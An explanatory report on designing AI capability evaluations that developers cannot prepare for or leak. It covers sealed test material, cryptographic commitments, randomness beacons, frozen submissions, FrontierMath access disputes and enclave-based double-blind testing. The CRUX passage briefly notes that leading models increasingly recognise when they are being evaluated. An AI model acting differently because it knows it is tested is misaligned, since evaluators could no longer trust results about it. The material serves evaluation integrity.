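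Developers can also improve the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what the model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn and condense its history when it grew too long. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

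The effect was also large for the next model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. If an evaluator reports only one of these scores and doesn't name the harness, readers can't tell which system was tested.

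Giving a harness better memory is a fair improvement, because it would help with any long task. But a harness could also contain advice about exploring grid games, and then the score would partly measure the developer's preparation. Somebody has to read the harness to tell which kind of improvement it contains, even when the games are hidden.

In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, although people could solve all the environments. The top score rose to 62.7% in under six months, so withholding the games did not keep them difficult for long. The rise could be due to better reasoning, a better harness, practice on similar games or leakage from earlier test runs, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

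### Disguising a familiar world and revealing the route late

Two older competitions tried to make preparation useless in a world that developers knew well. In MineRL, which began in 2019, a system had to learn to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. Any developer could study Minecraft for years and program in the whole sequence from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe.

For the 2020 competition, the organisers turned the player's inventory and actions into lists of numbers without stated meanings, so a developer could no longer simply write an instruction to craft a pickaxe. The system still saw a picture of the game. Developers also had to submit their learning program instead of a trained player. The organisers used the program to train a player from scratch, for four days on fixed hardware, in a version of the game whose surfaces looked different from those in the practice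 versions.

Retraining erased what a system had memorised during practice, but the developers kept what they had learned and could still choose a learning method that happened to suit Minecraft. The approach also depends on training that takes little compute. No evaluator can retrain a leading language model from scratch for each test, so only the disguise is of much use for such models, and a model that has read a great deal about Minecraft may recognise the game anyway.

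DARPA's 2005 Grand Challenge was a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The teams knew the date, the region and the sort of terrain, and they practised in the desert for months. DARPA kept the exact route secret until two hours before the start, when it gave each team a file of coordinates to follow, so nobody could rehearse the 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished it.

Two hours was still long enough to be useful. Carnegie Mellon's team had people and software ready to check the route against maps and images and to plan the vehicles' speeds in detail, so people made some of the judgements about the unfamiliar course. An evaluator who reveals a world before the freeze should assume that developers will use all the time they have. A developer today could have an AI system study the file and write code for it.

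### When the real world is the test

Kapoor and colleagues run CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on long tasks in real settings. They can't hide a setting like the App Store from developers, so they could keep only the next task secret. Even that is partly public, since they plan a new evaluation every one to two months and have named some of the areas, including AI research, AI governance and harder software engineering.

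They also gave up on concealing the test from the agent. They think leading models are increasingly good at recognising evaluations, and that a future agent might come across the project's published plans while working on something else. They argue that this does little harm in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. This is right about the agent's own knowledge, but if its developer had trained it on Apple's forms, its success would be weaker evidence of how well it copes with other bureaucracies.

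The evaluator also loses control over what the test contains. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to see how the agent would respond to objections from Apple's reviewers, but the reviewers raised none. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and checking for its decision accounted for about $975 of the run's roughly $1,000 cost.

In a later CRUX experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept the answers hidden by using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

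The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. A second model with different software did about as badly on one of the questions. A lack of resources is unlikely to explain the failures, since both original runs left more than half of the model budget unspent.

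The agents could search the whole internet without finding the answers, because they weren't online yet. Outsiders had in effect built these test worlds unintentionally, over months of research. The agents could still guess some things about them, though. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents proposed lines of research very similar to the authors' own.

Such a secret can be kept only for a limited time, because the authors want to publish. The authors and the conference's reviewers also know it, as well as the evaluators. Sharing the record afterwards can be difficult too. One of the two papers was still unpublished when Kirgis and colleagues reported their results, so they withheld the corresponding agent's paper and detailed logs. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge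 this bias but think the agents' papers were too poor for it to matter.

### Choosing between generated and hand-built worlds

Building test worlds by hand takes labour for each one, while generating them takes labour mostly at the start. In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023) timed a method that combines the two. A person describes the rules of a game in a formal language, and a program then randomly alters the description to produce about 100 candidate novelties in five minutes. The person picks a promising one, programs it into the game and tests it. This took two to four hours per novelty, not counting the initial description. At that rate, a library of 50 novelties would take 100 to 200 hours.

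Having a program generate candidate novelties and a person choose among them is also meant to increase variety. People who invent novelties unaided can get stuck on one kind, such as new objects, and a program doesn't have this bias. But a person still chooses which candidates to keep, so some of the bias may return.

Bercasio and colleagues kept novelties that greatly changed an existing player's performance. In Monopoly, paying players $1,000 for passing Go cut that player's wins by about a fifth, and letting owners collect rent only while they were in jail cut them by more than 99%. Such results show that a novelty hurts one particular player, but not that a better player could adapt to it. An evaluator has to check that separately, or the test may include worlds in which no player can do well.

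The usual way to check that people can solve a test world is to let them try it, which makes secrecy harder to maintain. The ARC Prize Foundation's designers review each other's proposals, colleagues play the prototypes, and outsiders then play the finished games. The studio also has programs play up to a million random moves to make sure that nobody can win the later levels by luck. But random play can't show that a person could solve a game by thinking about it.

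Suppose each person who sees a test world has a chance p of leaking it, independently of the others. If n people see it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is 1% for 10 people and 33% for 400, about the number the foundation recruited to test ARC-AGI-2. An evaluator can limit the damage by showing each tester only a few worlds and by waiting until after the testing to decide which worlds go into the hidden set. The foundation sorts its games into sets at the end of production.

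| How the evaluator gets the world | Cost | Variety | Realism | Who knows the secret beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generator draws it | High at first, then very low | Many worlds, possibly much alike | Usually low | Nobody knows the instance if the evaluator draws the seed at the last moment, but the generator's authors know the family |
| A person picks from generated novelties | Two to four hours each, after the initial description | Wider than one person's imagination | As high as the simulator's | The person who picks and anyone who helps with testing |
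| A studio builds it | Design, programming and human testing for every world | Few worlds, each with its own rules | Low in ARC-AGI-3, by design | Designers, colleagues and outside testers |
| The real world supplies it | About $1,000 for the app, and expert graders as well for the research papers | One or two tasks at a time | Full | The evaluators, and for unpublished research its authors and reviewers |

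Evaluators can also build the rules by hand and generate the details, as Gamage and colleagues did with the physics game Angry Birds. They designed eight novelties and applied each to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, which gave 40 templates. A program then varies features such as the positions of objects to make any number of tasks from each template. The human players they tested adapted better and faster than the AI systems.

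They made sure that no solution could avoid the novelty, which prevents the problem of the green properties in Monopoly. This also makes the novelty easy to detect, because a system only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. The program can generate unlimited tasks, but they draw on only eight novelties. A developer who learns of these can prepare for every task, so the evaluator must keep them secret and needs new ones once developers know them.

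## Freezing the system before the test worlds are drawn

Keeping a test world secret achieves little if the developer can still change the system after the world is revealed, so the developer has to stop work before then. The evaluator must also be prevented from changing the test after seeing the entries, since they could otherwise alter it to favour one of them. The following order of steps prevents both.

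1. The evaluator publishes the rules, including what the system will receive, what it may return, how much time and computing power it gets, and what happens if something breaks.
2. The evaluator finishes the test material, which may be a generator, a library of hand-built worlds or both, and seals it.
3. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the sealed material.
4. The developers hand in their systems, and from then on nobody may change them.
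5. A random draw that neither side controls selects the worlds.
6. The evaluator runs every system on the selected worlds.
7. The evaluator opens the material, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

Developers who learned the result of the draw before freezing their systems could tune them to it. An evaluator who knew the seed before committing to the generator could adjust the generator until that seed produced a convenient world.

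Contests for automated reasoning software have followed parts of this order for years. CASC's *Design Changes*, written for an early edition of a contest between theorem-proving programs, explains why. The organisers had lacked the computers to try out new problems, so they released them well in advance and relied on developers to test them and report the results. This let developers tune their programs to the problems. Once the organisers had a machine almost to themselves, they held the problem library back until the deadline for installing programs had passed. They also aimed for up to half the problems in each category to be new to the entrants. CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition* reports that in a recent edition the organisers still released the library only after the competition had started.

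Freezing a system before the test is drawn can stop its developers from tuning it to that particular test, even if they know what kind of test to expect. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that entrants chose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. But the entrants had voted on which families of problems would count towards the main ranking, so they knew what to prepare for. SV-COMP, a contest for programs that check other software, gives its entrants even more information. The dates in its *Community Meetings* show that the organisers froze the tasks on 7 November 2025, before the final deadline for tools later that month. That order suits a contest over a known set of tasks, but the results can't show how a tool copes with tasks its developers didn't know in advance.

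### The LLM Olympiad

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) gives the fullest written protocol for sealing and freezing. It proposes an occasional exam for language models, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose contestants prepare broadly and see the problems only on the day. Entrants would not know the types of task in advance.

Developers would know the rules from a published syllabus, which would give the input and output formats, the budgets, the scoring policy and what counts as a frozen entry. In Cruz and Aji's illustration, questions are limited to 12,000 characters and answers to 1,000, and the system has 30 seconds for each question.

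Tasks would come from an open call, and contributors normally could not enter a model in the same round. A small committee would choose and edit the tasks, screen them for overlap with existing material and look for loopholes in the scoring. It would then put the questions and scoring code into an encrypted archive and publish the archive's hash. Cruz and Aji also divide the work so that no group controls all of it. A steering committee would set the rules, the task committee would seal the tasks, a third group would run the entries and a fourth would write the report.

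If someone finds a bug in the scoring during the test, the organisers must disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry. Suppose the harness wrongly rejects any answer that ends with a space. One developer notices and complains, while another loses points for the same reason without realising. Rerunning only the first developer's entry would distort the ranking. Cruz and Aji also suggest allowing one retry after a temporary infrastructure failure and no others, since an evaluator who decides case by case can help a favourite.

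The test is vulnerable to leaks between the sealing of the tasks and the freezing of the systems. In Cruz and Aji's suggested timetable, the committee takes four weeks to select and seal the tasks, and the call for entries then runs for four to six weeks. During the call, the committee knows the tasks and developers can still change their systems, so only restricted access and rules on conflicts of interest prevent a leak. If the worlds were drawn after the freeze, leaking a particular world would no longer help developers, although a leaked generator or library still would.

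Cruz and Aji say they have not held an Olympiad, and nobody else appears to have held one since. They propose a pilot with five to ten tasks, and concede that with so few, the ranking may depend on which abilities the committee included. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) goes slightly further with a minimal prototype, PeerBench, a supervised test with secret, regularly renewed questions.

The nearest real case is the K Prize, a programming contest in which AI systems fix bugs that users have reported in real software. Its founder, Konwinski (2024), promised $1 million to the first open-source system to solve more than 90% of the problems, and said that the organisers would collect a new test set after the deadline for entries. He reported in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (2025) that 616 teams had entered and that collection could begin. Because the test set did not exist before the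 deadline, entrants could not tune their systems to it and organisers could not leak it.

The winner solved 7.5% of the problems, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. This low score is consistent with inflated scores on older, public tests but doesn't prove it, because the contest was aimed at smaller models and the problems may have been harder. Collecting the test late also leaves the organisers free to decide what to include. Before the material exists, they can limit this freedom by committing to the program that will collect and filter it.

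### What a commitment proves

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a commitment as the output of a procedure that takes a message and a random value. The commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the message, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it later as a different message.

Publishing a plain hash of a seed before the test binds the evaluator to that seed but may not hide it from the developer. Under SHA-256, a standard hash function, the hash of "1" begins 6b86b273 and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a, so the evaluator can't later pass one off as the other. But a developer can hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until the result matches the published hash. A 32-bit seed has 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a program that tries ten million a second will find the seed in at most about seven minutes, and the developer will know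 it before the test.

To prevent this, the evaluator hashes the seed together with a long random value, say 256 bits. The developer would then have to guess the random value too, and no computer can search 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities. After the test, the evaluator releases both the seed and the random value.

The evaluator also has to fix the length of each part beforehand. If it writes the two numbers one after the other, seed 1 followed by 2345 is the same text as seed 12 followed by 345. The evaluator could then open the commitment as either seed.

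An encrypted archive, as in the LLM Olympiad, needs no added random value to hide its contents, because nobody without the key can guess the encrypted file. However, some ciphers let a dishonest evaluator prepare one file that yields different contents under two keys. Committing to the key as well as the file rules this out.

Matching hashes show developers that the evaluator did not change the material after publishing the commitment, but not that the material stayed secret. The hashes would still match if the evaluator had sent the whole archive to a friend at one of the companies.

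Developers can't tell from a commitment whether the material was fair to begin with. Suppose an earlier version of a favoured system scores 50 on average across a generator's worlds, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An evaluator who privately tries 1,000 worlds will typically find one on which the system scores about 82. If the evaluator then commits to that world, the commitment won't reveal how it was chosen. An evaluator could also publish 20 commitments and later open only the most convenient one, so the rules should state how many there will be and require the evaluator to open them all.

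### Drawing a seed that nobody can choose

An evaluator can't pick a favourable world if the seed comes from an outside source and doesn't exist until after the freeze. SMT-COMP, a contest for solvers (programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true), has a rule for this. Its organisers use a seed to select formulas from a public library and to scramble them slightly, so that solvers can't recognise them by their wording.

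The rule is in the contest's current procedures, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026). Each entrant supplies a whole number. The organisers add these numbers, leaving out those from their own entries, and take the remainder after dividing by 2<sup>30</sup>. They then add the whole-number part of 100 times the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index on a day after the solvers are final.

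An early edition of SMT-COMP computed the seed from the entrants' numbers alone and published those numbers. The seven that counted added up to 1,674,572,519. The seed was the remainder after dividing this sum by 2<sup>30</sup> (1,073,741,824), which is 600,830,695. A seed computed this way is unpredictable if even one entrant picks a number at random and keeps it secret. But an entrant who sees the other numbers first can choose the seed. Without the number from the team behind a solver called Spear, the sum was 125,914,174. If that team had known this and wanted the seed to be 7, it could have submitted 947,827,657.

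Adding a stock index removes this power, as long as the market opens after the last entrant has chosen. In 2025, according to SMT-COMP, the solvers were final on 27 June and the organisers took the index value on 30 June. The 2026 rules refer to their timetable for the date, but the timetable doesn't include it. Another passage implies the day after the final deadline, but a seed rule should specify the day clearly, because otherwise an organiser could choose between seeds by choosing the day.

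A stock index is also fairly predictable. If it closes at 20,000 and next opens within 1% of that, the rule can produce only about 40,000 different values. This matters little when the seed only selects and scrambles formulas from a public library, but with a public world generator, a developer who knew the other entrants' numbers could generate every likely world and train on all of them before the freeze.

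Other contests use simpler rules that require more trust. CASC has drawn its problems with a seed supplied by its competition panel, so entrants have to trust the panel. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* describes how organisers at a French computing laboratory published their selection program for a 2025 contest and its seed, 2025. Anyone can repeat the selection, but the seed was predictable, and organisers who know a seed in advance can adjust the program to suit it. The CRIL organisers also recorded which version of a standard software library they had used, a useful precaution because the same seed can produce different random numbers on a different system.

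A better source is a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes new random numbers at regular times. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists as one of its aims preventing auditors from biasing a selection and the people they audit from knowing it in advance. NIST's beacon publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value carries a time stamp, a signature and the hash of the previous value, so even NIST can't alter an old value without detection. An evaluator can therefore announce weeks ahead that the seed will come from the value published at noon on a certain day. NIST still calls this version of the beacon a beta and a prototype.

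The evaluator and developers also have to trust that whoever runs the beacon doesn't know the values early. A newer beacon in Colorado reduces the need for trust by dividing the work among three organisations. NIST measures pairs of entangled photons, whose behaviour nobody can predict even in principle, and the University of Colorado Boulder turns the results into random bits. According to IEEE Spectrum, an independent randomness service also contributes a number, and each of the three keeps its own chain of hashes, linked to the others. Anyone who secretly changed an old result would also have to rewrite every later link.

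An evaluator can also combine values from several beacons. The operator of the last beacon to publish could then look at the other values and choose its own to get the result it wants. A draft NIST standard addresses this by requiring each value to come with a commitment to the randomness in the next one. The last operator has then already fixed its number, although it could still refuse to publish.

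### Keeping a publicly drawn world secret

A beacon value is public as soon as it appears. If the generator is public too, as Xu and Ren would allow, developers can build the test world as soon as the evaluator can. This does no harm if the evaluator already holds the frozen systems, but it is a serious problem if a system runs on the developer's own servers, where staff could study the world during the test.

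The evaluator can solve this by mixing the beacon value with a secret of its own.

1. Before the freeze, the evaluator picks a long random number, r, and commits to it along with the generator.
2. After the freeze, the beacon publishes its value, b, at the announced time.
3. The evaluator hashes r and b together and uses the result as the seed.
4. When testing ends, the evaluator releases r, and anyone can rebuild the seed and the world.

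The evaluator can't preview the world before the freeze because the beacon value b doesn't exist yet, and developers can't build it during the test because they don't know r. The commitment stops the evaluator from changing r after seeing b. An evaluator who dislikes the resulting world could still claim a technical fault and draw again. So the rules must state in advance which faults justify a new draw and which beacon value will replace the first.

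The evaluator also needs a rule for discarding unusable worlds. In the puzzle games that Ning and colleagues generated, automatic filters rejected 97% of levels, so an evaluator would need about 33 draws on average to get one usable level. If a person decided which levels to reject, that person would in effect be choosing the test. The evaluator should instead include the filtering program in the commitment, derive a numbered series of seeds from the first seed, and use the earliest one whose world passes the filter.

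The same method works for worlds built by hand. If an evaluator seals a library of 50 worlds and uses the seed to pick 10, there are about 10.3 billion possible selections. The evaluator knows every world in the library but can't pick the ones that suit a favoured system. The library must still be balanced, because if all 50 worlds favour one system, any selection from them will too.

### What the developer hands over

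A freeze has to cover everything that affects how the system behaves, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), harness, instructions, tools and settings. Kaulen and colleagues identify the exact version of the source code for most of the tools in their contest by listing a Git commit hash. But the hash doesn't cover the commercial software, such as Gurobi or MATLAB, that several of those tools also call. A container is more complete because it packages a program with the software it needs.

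The freeze can still allow the system to learn, and tests of novelty are often meant to measure that learning. The developer hands over the system's starting state and its method of learning, and the evaluator decides whether the system may carry anything from one world to the next. Winterer and colleagues forbid any carry-over. Each solver starts with a file system it can't permanently alter, the organisers' software deletes whatever the solver writes during the run, and the rules forbid the solver to contact other machines.

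Because nobody can repair a frozen system, a trivial mistake such as a wrongly formatted answer can ruin a test that took months to prepare. SMT-COMP reduces this risk with two deadlines. In 2026, entrants submitted a first version of their solver by 27 May and could update it until 10 June, though the organisers urged them to use that time only to fix bugs. Cruz and Aji propose a trial run to check the format of each entry. The evaluator should run this trial on practice worlds, so that it reveals nothing about the test worlds.

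A research team can also freeze its own work. *FLMNet* (2026) concerns a model that predicts whether people will click on an advertisement. Before reading any test data, the researchers fixed a written list of every saved model they would report. The list gave each model's checksum (a short fingerprint of the file) and the rule for judging the outcome, including how they would interpret a result in the opposite direction. Before opening the test data, a program measured each model again on separate validation data and rejected it if the result differed from the recorded one by more than two millionths.

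One model was missing when the researchers fixed the list, so they tested it later under a supplementary list and left it out of the judgement they had specified in advance. They also admit that their program can't detect whether someone has already read the test data and saved the results in a different folder. Their checksums use MD5, which is good enough to catch accidental changes. But attackers can create two different files with the same MD5 checksum, so an evaluator who doesn't trust the developer should use SHA-256.

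If developers will not hand over a model, the evaluator has to test it as a remote service. The developer names a version and promises not to change it during the test. Cruz and Aji point out that such a service can drift, behave differently under heavy load, or pass questions to undisclosed components, sometimes without anyone intending it. They would therefore report these results separately, as a lower tier of assurance.

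| What the developer provides | What the evaluator can establish | What could still change unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Source code with a version hash | It ran this version of the code | Outside programs and services that the code calls |
| A complete container, including any weights | It ran the same files in every test world | Very little, if the container has no network access and always starts from the same state |
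| A remote service with a version promise | The service returned these answers at these times | The model, its instructions, its tools and any human help |

Cruz and Aji suggest asking a service some questions twice to see whether it gives the same answers. Suppose the developer switches models halfway through and the new model answers one question in five differently. If ten questions appear both before and after the switch, the chance that at least one pair of answers disagrees is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. But many models vary their answers at random, so a disagreement doesn't prove a switch. Repeating questions also wouldn't detect a switch made before the first question.

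Konwinski avoided the problem by admitting only systems with open code and open weights, so the K Prize could not measure the closed models that many people use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a way to hold a provider to one private model. The provider publishes a commitment to the model, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that its answers came from that model, without revealing the weights. The proof covers only the computation it describes. If the service also includes a harness, search tools or people who can read the questions, the evaluator needs another way to control them, such as running the whole system in a secure enclave.

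## Running the test without handing it to the developer

A frozen system can still expose the test if it runs on the developer's own servers, because the service has to decrypt each question to answer it. Encryption in transit keeps out eavesdroppers but not the developer. *TRUCE*, a proposal for private testing from Microsoft Research India (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), points out that an evaluator who uses such a service has to trust the developer not to train on the questions it receives.

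An interactive world reveals more of itself to the developer than a list of questions does. The evaluator's software usually resends the whole history with each request, because the model would otherwise have no access to earlier moves. At the 50th move, a single request contains the instructions, 50 observations of the world and the 49 actions taken so far. The developer's staff could work out many of the world's rules from this transcript, even without its code.

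Rajore and colleagues cite a survey that tried to measure this exposure. It found that 42% of the research papers surveyed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in total about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The researchers behind those papers had used services whose terms allowed OpenAI to improve its models with users' conversations. The figures therefore count data that OpenAI could have trained on, whether or not it did.

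Exposure does little harm if the evaluator uses each world only once, nobody can help the system during the run, and the evaluator opens the world for inspection right afterwards. It matters much more if the evaluator wants to reuse a world. Suppose the evaluator tests a company's model in January and its successor on the same worlds in July. If the company kept the January transcripts, it has had six months to study them.

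### What each party sees and whom it has to trust

An evaluator can run a test on a private model in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What the evaluator sees | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service with no-logging terms | Every question or observation as it arrives | The system's answers | The evaluator trusts the developer to delete the material and keep it out of training |
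| Weights handed to the evaluator | Whatever the evaluator reports | The whole model | The developer trusts the evaluator to guard the weights and to run the test correctly |
| Trusted third party | The results | The results | Both trust the third party, which sees the model and the test |
| Secure enclave | Only what both sides agreed to release to it | Only what both sides agreed to release to it | Both trust the chip maker and the software in the enclave, and assume that the cloud provider and chip maker won't conspire |

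Under no-logging terms, the developer promises not to store the evaluator's requests. In Google DeepMind's announcement *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that such terms and strict contracts have long kept outside tests confidential. But the evaluator can't check whether the developer keeps the promise, and the developer can break it by accident. Rajore and colleagues note that developers find it hard to recognise test material in their own data and filter it out. A contract lets the evaluator sue only if somebody discovers the breach.

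An evaluator who has a model's weights can run the test without showing any of it to the developer. If the weights are already public, the developer gives up nothing. Developers of private models rarely agree to share theirs, because the weights required a huge investment and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Some evaluators get weights for tests that need them, such as reading a model's internal activity. But Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

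If a model's weights are public, an evaluator who lacks the hardware to run it can at least use a host other than the developer. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, describes testing DeepSeek-V3.2 on its hidden mathematics problems without sending them to DeepSeek. It used a company called Fireworks, after finding that the model did equally well there on public tests. Fireworks' service failed so often that Epoch tested the model on a random 100 of the 290 problems in the main set. For a model that solves 20% of them, this raises the standard error from about 2.3 to 4 percentage points. Epoch also had to trust Fireworks with the problems.

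Having a third party hold both the model and the test is the simplest way to protect each side from the other. But both sides have to trust that organisation, and it needs enough hardware to run the model. A thief who broke into it could also steal the model and the test together.

### FrontierMath and the limits of a contract

The mathematics problems that Epoch kept from DeepSeek belong to FrontierMath. Its history shows that outsiders may know little about who can see a hidden test. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email about them or use online editors, yet many didn't know that OpenAI was paying for their work and would receive it.

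Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not publicly name OpenAI until around 20 December, when OpenAI presented its model o3. In January 2025, Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

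In a comment on the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch called the lack of transparency a mistake and wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Other commenters asked how anyone could verify that. They also pointed out that OpenAI could keep its word and still run trial versions of its models on the problems, then keep whichever changes raised the score. A system tuned this way would not be facing an unfamiliar test, even if it had never been trained on the problems. The commenters didn't claim to know that OpenAI had done this.

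The withheld set was also unfinished when OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25% of the problems, the score that most needed checking. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote in January that he believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished the set and run its own test of o3.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) describes how the private problems were later divided into two parts and compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on each. The hardest of the private problems are in Tier 4.

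| | Private problems | Problems OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI's access had helped the model, it should have scored higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It did in Tiers 1–3 but scored lower on them in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. This is weak evidence that access made no difference, because the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage. With only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, a gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to stand out from chance.

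"Withheld" also means different things in the two rows. OpenAI has every problem in Tiers 1–3 and could pay mathematicians to solve the 53 whose solutions it lacks. For 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, Epoch gave it neither the problem nor the solution. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro on the tier through OpenAI's web app and API, so each run sent the text of the withheld problems to OpenAI's servers. Across these runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of which were withheld.

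In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4. Epoch AI had corrected the problems by then, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them. If the split is about the same as before, the solutions OpenAI received can't fully explain this score, because a model that could only repeat them would get about 58%. But comparing the model's scores on the two parts isn't useful here, because it solves nearly all the problems in both.

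Epoch AI has since changed its terms. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, it offers anyone the programs that check solutions for a fee and promises not to give any organisation exclusive access, according to its *FrontierMath* page. This removes one company's advantage but doesn't keep developers away from the test.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

With an enclave, the evaluator doesn't have to rely on the developer's promise alone. As Trask, Messing and colleagues explain, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them, which it uses to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a different key that it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave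 stops. Because of this encryption, a cloud provider who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

That protects the test from the cloud provider. The software inside the enclave could still copy the test to the developer, so both parties check the software before sending anything.

1. While the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it. These hashes are called measurements.
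2. The chip signs a report of the measurements. The report also includes a random number chosen by the party that is checking, which proves that the report is new, and a public key that the enclave has just made.
3. The party compares the measurements with the ones it expects. To find out what to expect, it can compile the published source code itself or rely on somebody it trusts to do so. This works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same file.
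4. If all the measurements match, the party uses the enclave's public key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and sends its data.

If a developer had added one line to that software to save the questions to disk, one of the measurements would be different and the evaluator would send nothing.

The two sides may also want to hide some of their code from each other. A developer's code can reveal how its model works, and an evaluator's code can reveal how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code uses only functions on the list.

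### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 that outside organisations had tested one of its private models in this way. It calls the method double-blind because the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the test. In the first of two pilots, AVERI, a non-profit institute for evaluating AI, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Both pilots used PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, to manage the exchange of code and approvals.

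Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. The developer and evaluator agree to run a test. One of them rents and starts the enclave, which gives it one privilege, the power to switch the enclave off.
2. Both ask the enclave for its signed measurements and check them.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can provide a mock, a fake model or test with the same interface as the real one. The other side writes and debugs its code with the mock.
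4. Each side uploads its code and its real model or test through an encrypted connection.
5. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the key to its memory disappears.

The pilot ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and a confidential mode. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown, which they did not measure in the pilot.

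The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful responses. No model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in that country in particular.

The design releases only aggregate figures, such as the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. In the AVERI pilot, however, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's full answers, which they would also have received from an ordinary service. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, so AVERI's access to the answers doesn't weaken the protection against the developer.

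The pilots show that a large developer and two outside evaluators could agree on such a procedure and complete it with material that each side wanted to protect. Trask and colleagues don't publish scores or the number of prompts, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the tests were. They also don't report any attempt to break into the system. Most of them work for Google or OpenMined, and an independent attack would be better evidence of the system's security than a successful run.

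Flash-Lite is also a small model that ran on a single graphics processor. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to such clusters.

### The 2024 trial and the cost of agreeing

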